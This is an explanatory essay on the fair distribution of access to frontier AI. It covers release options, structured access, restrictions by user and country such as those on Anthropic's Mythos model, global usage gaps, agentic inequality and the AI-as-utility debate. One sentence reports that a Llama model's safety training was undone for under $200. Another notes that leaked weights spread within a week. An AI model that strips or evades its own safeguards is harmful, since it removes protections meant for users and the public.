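# Distributive justice in access to advanced AI, and the case for and against controlling its spread

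## What does it mean to distribute access to advanced AI, or to control its spread?

Distributive justice is the part of ethics concerned with how people should share benefits, burdens and opportunities. Philosophers have mostly applied it to income, wealth and jobs, but it also applies to advanced AI, meaning general-purpose systems that are among the most capable of their time. The industry calls these frontier models. A few companies in a few countries build them. Those companies, and sometimes their governments, decide who may use them, in what form and how soon. Deliberately limiting who gets a capability is called controlled diffusion.

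In the spring of 2026, the US company Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, at first only to selected organisations. Banks in both the US and Europe run ageing software, but only some of them could use the model to search it for flaws. JPMorgan Chase was one of the selected organisations and Bank of America was testing the model internally, the Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) reported that senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no bank there that had it. European banks were still waiting in mid-May. By then, the US government had stepped into their talks with Anthropic on national security grounds, according to Payment Expert (2026).

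In Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026), Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, called for preventing misuse of the technology and also said that "all relevant institutions should have access" to it, so that competition stayed fair.

### Access, benefit and control

The American banks had access, meaning they could use the model in practice. That takes permission, money, an internet connection and skill. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people can afford it, operate it and get something useful out of it. One example is Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta had published. Running a copy on one's own machines took at least eight specialised chips, which cost about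 $25,000 each in early 2025, or about $200,000 in total before the cost of servers. A university without that money was allowed to run the model but couldn't, unless it could rent the hardware.

Benefit is the good a person gets from AI, whether by using it or through services, lower prices or transfers of money. It can reach people who never use the system. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery that someone could also use to design toxins. A few researchers could use it under supervision while patients everywhere receive the medicines. Most other people would gain little from using such a tool themselves, so access can also bring little benefit.

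A similar arrangement now exists for software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer a suggested patch or an alert. Customers cannot instruct the model themselves, so a bank that buys such a product benefits from Mythos without having access to it.

Control is the power to decide how a system is built, changed, priced, offered or withdrawn. Having access to a system gives a user very little of this power. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives vetted security workers capabilities that the public does not get, but the company sets what each user may do. It may also narrow or end that access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A body that did not build the model can also have control over it. Fortune (2026)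 reported that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred every foreign national from Anthropic's newest models, including the company's own non-citizen staff.

People who call for "democratising" AI often misunderstand each other because they want different things. Seger and colleagues found four meanings of the term: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and a public say in governance. Wider use distributes access, profit sharing distributes benefits, and the other two distribute parts of control.

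Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have the opportunity to benefit. They treat a right to a say in governance separately. A reader could accept their whole case and still oppose giving everyone access to every model.

### The range of release options

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the contrast between "open" and "closed" models, common in public argument, a false dichotomy. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, had already described six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), ranging from fully closed, through staged release and two forms of online service, to downloadable and fully open. For questions of fairness, distinguishing five options is enough.

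| Option | Who can use the model | Who can change it | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept inside the company | Staff whom the company chooses | The developer | Yes |
| Trusted access | Vetted organisations and individuals | The developer; users only as far as it allows | Yes, user by user |
| Public service with safeguards | Anyone who can sign up and pay, in the countries served | The developer; users only as far as it allows | Yes, for one user or for all |
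| Open weights | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone with computing power and some skill | No; copies stay in circulation |
| Full publication | Anyone with enough computing power | Anyone, including by retraining it from the start | No; copies stay in circulation |

When a model is fully closed, outsiders may not know it exists. It can still affect them, because a company can use it in a product.

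Trusted access and public services both rest on an idea that Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, named structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a trained model as both information, in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does work. Publishing the file gives people both, but a developer can instead keep it on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet. They then get only the tool, and the developer can limit what they do with it.

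Developers can place two sets of controls on a model. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Developers can build them into the software or into the procedure for admitting users. For example, a developer worried about medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or turn away applicants who want to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model or building their own version, which would otherwise let them get around the use controls.

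Shevlane argues for structured access partly because the alternative, publishing some of the information and withholding the rest, works poorly. Researchers at Microsoft tried that in 2019 with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it for anything. Disclosing more or less would not have limited them to good uses. With GPT-3, which Shevlane treats as an early example of structured access, OpenAI gave approved users access through an online interface. It sorted their proposed uses into safe ones, forbidden ones and ones to judge case by case, and it could later change those rules or remove a user's access.

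All of this depends on the model's weights not leaking. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and Seger and colleagues note that the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later. Vetting people who download a model is therefore a much weaker control than vetting people who use it remotely.

A developer that releases open weights deliberately gives up this control. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that a company can monitor and limit the use of a model it hosts, revoke access, repair safeguards, and retire the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. They also cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. But users benefit from the developer's loss of control. A hospital that runs its own copy keeps its patients' data on its own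 systems and can adapt the model to a language the developer neglected, and no company can switch it off. Toh and Jain acknowledge most of these advantages and object to open weights only for the most capable systems.

Full publication adds the training data, the code and the documentation. BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built in the open, is one example. Outsiders can study the data such a model learned from and, if they can pay for the computing, train a different one.

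### Restrictions by capability, user, purpose, country and time

A developer that does not publish a model still has to decide what access to allow, and it can limit that access in several ways.

Some restrictions apply to capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work in cybersecurity and biology, and vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. Other restrictions apply to users. In the Cyber Verification Program, an individual can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, and an organisation in the highest can name at most 25 people. The program also restricts purposes, so a firm approved to test its own systems needs a second approval to do the same work for clients.

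Restricting access by country is complicated because a company's address, owners and staff may be in different countries. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve firms that are more than 50% owned by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those firms operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives the reasons, including the concern that such firms could use its models to speed up their own AI development. The criterion in the June 2026 order was instead the nationality of the individual user.

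The remaining variable is when people get access. In a staged release, the developer opens a system to progressively wider groups, intending a general release at the end. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months while it studied the harms. Restrictions on users or countries can also turn out to be delays. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders, had no Indian members at first. Some Indian organisations joined in June 2026, and in November a software company in Jaipur announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, as reported in The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026).

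These differences matter morally because a firm that fails a security check can fix the fault and apply again, whereas a person with the wrong passport can do very little, so a rule that excludes both needs a separate defence for each exclusion.

### Principles of justice

Most of the standards for judging who gets what come from seven ideas in political philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* treats such principles as guidance for choices that societies face now, including the choice to leave things as they are. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that these principles extend to AI because they apply to institutions that deeply shape people's life chances, and AI systems already help decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment or bail.

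Strict equality would give everyone the same level of goods and services, on the ground that people are moral equals. The usual objection is that everyone can be materially better off if incomes differ. Equality of opportunity is a weaker requirement that positions be open to all applicants and filled on merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2002) points out that a society could meet this standard even if only the children of the wealthy acquired the skills to qualify.

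Priority to the worst off is the idea behind the American philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls ranked this principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so a society may not restrict basic liberties to make its poorest members richer.

Sufficiency means that everyone should have enough. Inequality above that line is not wrong in itself. This limits Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights, because a claim based on basic needs weakens as people's needs are met and no longer applies once they are fully met.

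Luck egalitarians object to inequalities that come from luck but accept those that come from choices people are responsible for. They reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no one deserves the family they are born into or their innate abilities. The same reasoning clearly applies to country of birth.

The capabilities approach, which began with the economist Amartya Sen, focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. The same AI subscription is much more useful to someone who can read its answers and act on them than to someone who cannot.

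Freedom from domination means not living under someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master still lacks this freedom. However well AI users have been treated, their freedom by this standard depends on who can cut off their access, for what reasons, and whether anyone can overrule that decision.

Most work on these principles concerns the members of a single society. An American bank and a German one do not belong to the same society in that sense, and philosophers disagree about how far the principles apply across borders.

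### Dual use and the central conflict

A dual-use technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. teiss reported that Nagel called Mythos a "double-edged sword" because the model can strengthen digital security but can also help attackers exploit weak points. Shevlane adds that even a system designed purely for good ends may serve bad ones after someone modifies it. Safe design therefore does not settle whether a model is safe to publish.

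Releasing a dual-use model widely may spread both its benefits and its dangers, and may weaken the hold of the few companies and governments that would otherwise decide for everyone. Restricting it may contain the danger, but may also limit the benefits and strengthen that hold. The AI Safety Book's *Distribution* describes a choice between two kinds of misuse, because wide access raises the risk from members of the public while tight control raises the risk from officials and elites. Solaiman also treats the tension between sharing power and containing harm as central to every release decision.

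The claim about power is the least certain of the three. Shevlane argues that open release gives each person freedom to use the technology, which is different from power over how others use it. Some tools mainly help people who already have authority. For example, an employee who downloads workplace surveillance software cannot use it to monitor the boss. Seger and colleagues apply the point to democracy, arguing that if a public voted to keep a dangerous model closed, its members would be exercising control over AI by giving up access to it.

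## How unequal is access today, and does access by itself help people?

Most statistics on access count the people who have used any generative AI tool, so someone using a free chatbot counts the same as someone using the strongest model. Microsoft's latest estimate, reported in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026), is that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used such a tool in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 28.8% in the Global North, roughly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, while Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* put some of the least developed countries in Africa and Asia below 10%. The United States ranked only 21st despite building advanced AI, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* (2026).

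The gap between North and South is widening in percentage points. It was 12.1 points in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures Microsoft (2026) published in May, and 12.6 points in the second. But the ratio stayed at about 1.8 to 1, because both shares grew by roughly 5% over the quarter. If that continues, the gap in points will keep growing even though poorer countries are not falling behind in relative terms.

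These are estimates, and some are weak. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which takes anonymised data sent back by Microsoft's products and adjusts it for device access and phone use. The data come mainly from Windows computers and from products such as Bing and Copilot, according to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026). They cover Apple devices only in part, and Microsoft lacked consolidated data for China, Russia and Iran. ETN adds that the count omits some newer AI services and that a wider count, due in the next report, should raise China's figure in particular. China's 16.4% for the first quarter is therefore probably too low, and so is the figure for the Global South if Microsoft includes China there, as is usual.

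### How much people use it

These figures count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who works with one all day. Measures of how much people use AI show far larger gaps. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) compared visits to ChatGPT per internet user in May 2025. The rate in high-income countries was nearly 50 times that in low-income countries, 8 times that in lower-middle-income countries and 3 times that in upper-middle-income countries. The comparison leaves out people who are offline, so the gap between whole populations is wider still. But it covers only ChatGPT, which has little presence in China, and the data are more than a year old.

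Anthropic publishes similar figures for its model Claude, adjusted for population. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), the 20 countries with the highest use accounted for 48% of the total in February 2026, up from 45% in the previous report. Within the United States, use became less concentrated, with the share of the top five states falling from 30% in August 2025 to 24% six months later. But convergence has slowed, and Anthropic now expects the states to reach roughly equal use in five to nine years, up from its earlier estimate of two to five.

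National income explains part of the difference in AI use between countries, but researchers disagree about how much. Anthropic found that a 1% rise in income per head goes with a 0.7% rise in Claude use per head. Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reexamined the same data and found that the relationship does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If he is right, AI use in these countries depends heavily on factors other than income.

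AI use also varies widely within rich countries. WAM's *AI adoption accelerates across OECD; major gaps persist among businesses and generations* (2026) covers a survey of OECD members, most of which are wealthy. In 2025, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Among firms, 52% of those with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 20% of all firms with ten or more. Not all of this gap is due to exclusion, since 43% of the older adults saw no need for AI, while only 12% cited a lack of skills and 9% a lack of awareness. People who have considered AI and declined it have no obvious complaint of injustice, but some who see no need for it may never have seen a use that would suit them.

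### What a subscription costs

Individual plans with better models and higher limits than the free version commonly cost $20 a month. The table compares that price with average national income per person, using World Bank figures for 2024. For Rwanda, it uses the maximum income per person for a country classed as low-income, which was $1,135 a year.

| Country | Average income per person per month | Share taken by a $20 plan |
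|---|---|---|
| United States | about $7,000 | 0.3% |
| India | about $220 | 9% |
| Rwanda | at most $95 | at least 21% |

National income includes company profits and government revenue, so most people earn less than these averages and the true shares are higher. The plan also requires an internet connection. Mahler and colleagues report that in low-income countries a 5-gigabyte mobile data package costs more than 15% of the average person's budget. Food takes about 60%. Someone living on $95 a month would spend about $91 of it on food, data and the plan.

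People who use free versions of AI don't pay for a subscription, but they still pay for internet data. Free versions also exclude the best models and the longest tasks, so price affects both whether people use AI and the quality of the AI they use.

### Computing power, language and electricity

The machines that run AI are even more unevenly spread than its users. According to Mahler and colleagues, high-income countries had 77% of global data-centre capacity in June 2025, middle-income countries had 23%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The United States had 200 times as many servers per person as middle-income countries and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries.

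A lack of data centres limits a country's access to AI less than one might expect from the numbers. Countries trade computing power easily, so a person in Malawi can use a model that runs in Virginia. The main thing such a country lacks is control over the service.

Language is also a barrier to using AI. English accounts for nearly half of web addresses and a disproportionate share of the high-quality text that developers use for training. Models are often less accurate in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries. Microsoft found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for national income and internet access. Some evidence suggests that better models can narrow this gap. Microsoft attributes part of the rapid growth in AI use in Asia in early 2026 to models' improvement in Asian languages, and in the following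 quarter use in South Korea rose by 3.5 percentage points, more than in any other country.

Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people, half the world, lack the basics needed to use AI (electricity, an internet connection and a device). The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that, as of 2024, 32% of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa had no regular electricity and 68% had no consistent internet connection. Many adults in poorer countries own a basic phone but not a smartphone. In 2023, fewer than 5% of people in low-income countries had basic digital skills, such as sending email or searching the web.

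### Agentic inequality

Counting users will become less informative as AI systems called agents carry out long tasks on their own. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people differ in their access to agents, or in the quality or number of agents they have.

An agent is available to a person if it is on sale, legal and technically able to run where they live, and if they can afford and use it. A working agent needs both a model and software that connects the model to other systems. Few companies supply that software well, so having a chatbot is not enough.

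An agent's quality includes how well it reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which outside tools and databases it can use, and how it tends to behave. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and tool use to matter most. An agent that cannot reach a bank's or a government's systems can only give advice. One of these qualities can improve without the others, so cheaper reasoning would not help much if a few platforms still decided which agents may connect to them.

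Quantity is the number of agents a person or organisation can run at once. Several agents can try different approaches to a problem in parallel, and studies that Sharp and colleagues cite found larger gains on harder tasks. The gains shrink quickly when the agents are similar, and a varied group of weaker agents can sometimes do better than one strong agent. A poorer user could therefore partly make up for lower-quality agents by running more of them, if running many were cheap.

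Unequal access to AI agents differs from older gaps in access to computers or the internet in two ways. A user can hand over work to many agents, which is closer to employing staff than to owning a better tool. Agents may also work directly against each other on behalf of their users. Suppose a large landlord's agents draft and pursue hundreds of claims against tenants. A tenant with a free chatbot would be worse off than before, despite having access to AI, because the landlord's capacity has grown by more. Giving every tenant a basic model would not necessarily remove this relative disadvantage.

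Much of this is still a forecast. Sharp and colleagues say that agents could also narrow existing gaps, for instance by filling in benefit forms or comparing prices for people who cannot hire help. Some studies of AI as an assistant found that less experienced workers gained most from it. It is unclear whether that will hold when the agent does the whole job and nobody needs the less experienced worker.

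### Expensive to build, cheap to adapt

The World Bank distinguishes three things a country can do with AI: adopt existing tools, adapt them to local conditions, or advance the technology by building its own frontier models. Very few countries can afford the last. The largest US companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Most leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and this lead tends to grow because skilled researchers, investors and successful firms attract each other.

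Adapting a model costs far less than building one. A developer can take an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen, train it further on local text or connect it to local documents, and offer the result through a messaging app. Latin America's Latam-GPT and Southeast Asia's SEA-LION are examples of adapted models. The World Bank expects adaptation to bring developing countries the largest benefits, partly because unadapted tools often fail. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A tool that screens diabetics for eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. In both cases, people had access to a working system but got less from it than its designers intended.

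A country that relies on AI models built abroad is exposed to decisions made there. In response, the World Bank advises governments to use models, cloud services and tools from several providers, so that they can switch without rebuilding their systems, according to the Financial Express. It does not recommend full "AI sovereignty".

Using several suppliers is sensible protection against a price rise or a failure at one company. It protects less well against a government order, because suppliers based in the same country may all have to obey it. A country worried about that would need suppliers under different governments, or open-weight models running on machines it controls. Relying on open-weight models depends on developers continuing to publish good ones, and the World Bank notes that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Adapting models is cheap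 today partly because other people paid to build them and then gave them away, which they may stop doing.

### Does an AI tutor help students learn?

Education is a good place to test whether access helps people, because researchers can give a tool to some students but not others and compare their results. Studying is also a common use of AI in poorer countries. Anthropic (2026) found that use of Claude for coursework is highest where income per head is lowest.

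The World Bank reports that AI tutoring has meaningfully improved learning in several countries, and it can be inexpensive. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor called Rori works by text message on basic phones. Two half-hour sessions a week over eight months produced nearly a full year of learning and cost about $5 per student, a quarter of the price of one month of the $20 plan.

Rori's pupils worked in regular sessions with a tool built for teaching mathematics, whereas a student with a general chatbot can ask it for the answers. The World Bank sees early signs in classrooms that students are letting AI do thinking they would otherwise have done themselves, so their homework could improve while they learn less.

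Which pupils gain also matters to anyone who cares about the worst off. If stronger pupils gain most, a programme can raise the average and narrow the gap between a poor country and richer ones while widening the gap inside each classroom. Whether that counts as progress depends on whether the weaker pupils also learned more than they would have without the tutor, which an average cannot show.

Pupils can also gain when only the teacher has access. The World Bank finds that generative AI improves teaching by helping teachers plan lessons, prepare materials that match their pupils' level and give quicker feedback. Teachers could do this with one connected laptop in the staff room, even if the school could not give every pupil an AI tutor.

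### Can poor countries skip stages of development?

Developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). Most poor countries have too few doctors, agricultural advisers and trained officials, and educating enough of them can take generations. An AI system can supply some of that expertise now to anyone with a phone. It can also let less qualified staff do more. For example, a nurse can use it to screen medical images that would otherwise wait for a specialist.

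Some AI tools already help people. Nuru, a phone app that works offline, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers did. A randomised trial in 40 Kenyan health facilities found that mothers with access to the PROMPTS chatbot knew more and sought care more often. In the Indian state of Telangana, some farmers who received AI weather forecasts saved up to $560 each, and they didn't have to operate a model themselves to benefit.

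AI has also spread unusually fast. Lower-income countries took up the steam engine about 80 years later than rich ones did, and computers and the internet about 20 years later. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic.

The opposing argument is that people need more than expertise. They also need what economists call complements, the other inputs that make a technology productive, such as power, roads, literacy, reliable data, competent management and working institutions. Advice helps only someone who can receive it, understand it and act on it. Cough Against TB, an Indian tool that screens for tuberculosis from the sound of a cough, correctly flagged nine in ten people. Those people then need a test to confirm the result and, if it is positive, a course of drugs. A clinic that has neither cannot act on the tool's warning.

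Literacy is an even more basic limit. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, so a tutor that works by text message will mostly reach children who can already read. Voice calls avoid this problem for some purposes, but the model must still handle the caller's language well.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about which shortage matters most in a given place. AI can quickly fill the gap in a district that has clinics, medicines and nurses but no radiologist, while a better model changes very little in a district without electricity. The claim that AI can let a country skip the slow training of some specialists is therefore quite well supported, although there is much weaker evidence that it can let a country skip decades of general development. The World Bank acknowledges that definitive evidence of AI speeding up growth, or improving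 public services at scale, is hard to find. Only 0.2% of articles on the use of AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

The promise of a decade also depends on governments acting quickly to close the gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutions. Most of these took other countries a long time to build. The World Bank writes that infrastructure is not built overnight and that education accumulates gradually, so closing the gaps may itself take more than ten years. Of the 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda had published a national AI strategy by mid-2026.

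Getting access to AI late could have lasting effects, because skill with AI may come from practice. People who get access later would then start behind those who already have it, even when both use the same model. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations about 4 percentage points more often than newer users, after adjusting for the task, the country and the model. However, Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it, which would raise the success rate of long-term users even if practice didn't help.

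## Is advanced AI infrastructure in the way electricity is?

Governments in rich countries made sure that almost every home got electricity, including homes that private companies had thought too expensive to serve. People who want the same for AI can point to the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that "AI is the new electricity," which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote.

Comparing AI to electricity can mean that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is infrastructure, or that it should reach people through a regulated utility. Only the third claim concerns who must provide access to whom. Steam engines and semiconductors are standard examples of general-purpose technologies, but no government has guaranteed every household a supply of either.

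### Is it a general-purpose technology?

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual criteria for a general-purpose technology in 1995. It is pervasive, meaning that many industries can adapt it to different tasks. It keeps improving, and it leads to further inventions that make the original more valuable, as the refrigerator and the radio did for electricity.

*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) applies these criteria to generative AI. The evidence on pervasiveness is mixed. A US Census Bureau survey found about 17% of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey had reported 88% a few months earlier. The Census sample represents all firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's consists largely of big corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but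 only 13% used it daily.

The other two criteria are easier to meet. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months up to 2024, and the price of a given amount of computing on graphics chips fell by 24% a year for 17 years. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as a further invention because it let the public talk to models that had previously required some programming. Coding agents and software that connects models to robots came later. Baily and colleagues find the evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology suggestive. Calvino and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?*, but warned that productivity gains may be slow to appear.

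This part of the comparison holds up fairly well, so a great deal depends on how AI spreads. But markets may spread a general-purpose technology well enough without help, as they largely did with semiconductors.

### Is it infrastructure?

The legal scholar Brett Frischmann (2005) offers a more demanding test, under which a resource must meet three conditions to count as infrastructure. People can share it, at least up to a point, without leaving less for each other. They want it mainly for what they can produce with it. And they can use it to produce many kinds of goods, including ones that nobody sells. Roads, telephone networks and electricity grids qualify, and so do lakes and ideas.

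A model's weights meet the sharing condition completely, since one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's. The computers that run the model meet it only in part because, like a road, they can serve extra users without delaying others only when they aren't busy. Frischmann describes three responses to congestion: build more capacity, let all users bear the delay, or keep one class of traffic off the road at busy times so that the rest can move freely. AI companies take the third approach when they lower the limits for free users during high demand.

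Most demand for AI also comes from what people make with it, such as software, lesson plans or insurance claims. Some people chat with a model for pleasure, but Frischmann counts roads as infrastructure even though some people drive for pleasure. The range of products is wide enough too. An advertising agency uses a model to make something it sells, a scientist uses one for research that anyone can read, and a tenant uses one to write to the council.

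If AI is infrastructure in this sense, markets will probably undersupply it for some uses. A scientist working on a cheap treatment for a neglected disease can pay only what the grant allows, even if the benefit to patients would be enormous, and nobody can measure that benefit well in advance. An advertising agency captures most of what its work is worth, so it can pay accordingly.

Frischmann's case for open access to infrastructure depends on what users produce with it. Where they mostly produce private goods, he thinks the case rests largely on concerns about monopoly and anticompetitive behaviour. It is stronger where they produce public or non-market goods, because prices then also fail to reflect the use's value to society. The same AI model serves all of these uses, so his theory supports cheap access for scientists better than it supports a general subsidy.

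Sociologists use the word "infrastructure" differently. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that AI becomes infrastructure when organisations build it into planning, services and everyday decisions, often to the point where people stop noticing it. The paper concludes that the public must take part in governing AI, which is a claim to shared control rather than to access. Sharp and colleagues warn that if governments start designing public services around AI agents, citizens without an agent will be at a disadvantage. In that case, a tax office could turn AI into infrastructure by making an agent the normal way to file a return.

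### What makes something a utility

A regulated utility is a public or private company that accepts special duties in return for its position in a market. The arrangement is usually based on three ideas.

A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two firms could, however they divided the output. Local power lines are the usual example, because a second set on the same street would double the cost of the wires with little benefit to anyone. But a lone supplier can overcharge or let quality decline, so a regulator controls prices and standards.

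Universal service is a duty to supply everyone in an area, including customers who cost more to reach than they pay. Non-discrimination is a duty to offer similar customers the same terms and not to turn people away without good reason. For example, a supplier may not refuse customers because they compete with another part of its business.

American power companies had local monopolies for decades without serving most of the countryside. In 1935, fewer than 11% of American farms had electric service, compared with 90% of city residents, according to MNopedia, an online encyclopedia of Minnesota. The figure for farms varied by state, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council puts it at 47.5% in Washington and 5.5% in Montana. Lines cost more per customer to build and maintain where farms were far apart, and many companies were reluctant to build them.

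President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration in May 1935 to lend money for rural power lines. The agency first approached private companies, which already had the equipment, but they could not or would not accept its terms, according to *Rural Electrification Administration 1934-1941*. It then turned to farmer-owned cooperatives. In Douglas County, Minnesota, farmers joined one for $2.50 a share. The cooperative received a $50,000 loan at 2% interest in July 1936 to build 56 miles of line, and the first 45 farms had power in September 1937, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*. Farmers also needed to see what they could use electricity for. A Minnesota farm that opened to the public in June 1937 to demonstrate this drew more than 34,000 visitors within two years.

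An act of May 1936 turned the agency from an emergency measure into a lasting lender. By the 1960s, more than 98% of American farms had electricity. The agency's borrowers served only about half of those farms, but their example often prompted other suppliers to serve the rest. About 99% of farms have electricity today, according to the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association's *REA at 90 Years*.

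Private lenders and power companies had not offered these farmers a way to spread the cost of a power line over many years. The government gave them cheap long-term loans, which they repaid. The law allowed them to form their own companies to borrow the money, and the 1936 act provided for the lending to continue.

Unlike electricity, AI costs a developer about the same to provide in a village as in a city, once people have power, a device and a connection. The precedent therefore applies most directly to people who still lack one of those basics, and to the power lines and broadband that would reach them. It applies less well to people who are already online but cannot afford a subscription. They need a lower price or a subsidy rather than loans to build lines.

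### Which parts of the AI industry resemble a utility?

AI reaches its users through several industries, of which chipmaking is the most concentrated. An OECD policy brief of June 2026 reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, which train and run most models. High fixed costs and long development times make it hard for others to enter. But a large market share does not prove a natural monopoly. It can also come from a temporary lead in design, and Google, AMD and Intel are trying to catch up.

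Universal service makes little sense for chips, since households do not need them. Non-discrimination matters much more because if a dominant chipmaker supplied its business partners first during a shortage, it could determine which other companies were able to build a competitive model.

The three largest cloud computing providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, an oligopoly in which they compete for customers. They can still favour their own AI products or those of companies they have invested in, so the law journal article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* proposes "compute neutrality", with nationalising the supply of computing only as a last resort.

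A form of universal service for researchers and public bodies could also make sense in cloud computing. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, and the philanthropist Vilas Dhar compare an engineer in London, who can test a new version of a crop forecast every half hour, with one in Lagos, who may wait days for each run. India has committed to offer 38,000 processors at subsidised rates, but Gill and Dhar point out in *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure* that these do little for a researcher in Accra without agreements on access and scheduling. The example they want to follow is the computing grid that particle physicists built to share data from CERN, which links 170 centres in 42 countries.

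Economists and lawyers disagree most about the models themselves. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the most advanced models tend towards natural monopoly. Training costs a great deal, answering one more question costs very little, and a single model can serve many industries. In principle, a single producer would be most efficient, since several firms training similar models repeat the same expense.

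Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the fixed cost is small compared with the market. They use an estimate of $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run it for its users, against revenue of more than $10 billion. On those figures, one firm could serve everyone for $6 billion, while two firms sharing the same customers would together spend $7 billion. The market would still meet the definition of a natural monopoly, but a one-sixth increase in costs is a modest price for competition if competition brings lower prices and better models.

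McNish (2026) thinks the textbook definition of natural monopoly is too narrow. It still treats natural monopoly as an exception to perfect competition, which economists stopped believing was the rule a century ago, so hardly any real industry seems to qualify. McNish proposes replacing it with a five-part test to help decide when large technology firms need non-discrimination rules, forced separation of their businesses or requirements to work with competitors' products.

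Goldstein and Salib have a stronger argument, which is that competitors can quickly imitate the leading models. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a clearly better one for just over $5 million, excluding research costs. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, they write, a second company could soon have built its own line and competed on price. They also doubt that a large user base gives the leader a lasting advantage, because developers now rely much less on user data and improve models mainly by having them practise on problems with checkable answers.

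The OECD's figures mostly support them. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of language model developers rose from 9 to 47, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers offering the best quality available at some price has risen from two to eight in three years. But an agent uses far more computing per task than a chatbot, so the cost of a task can rise even as the price per word falls.

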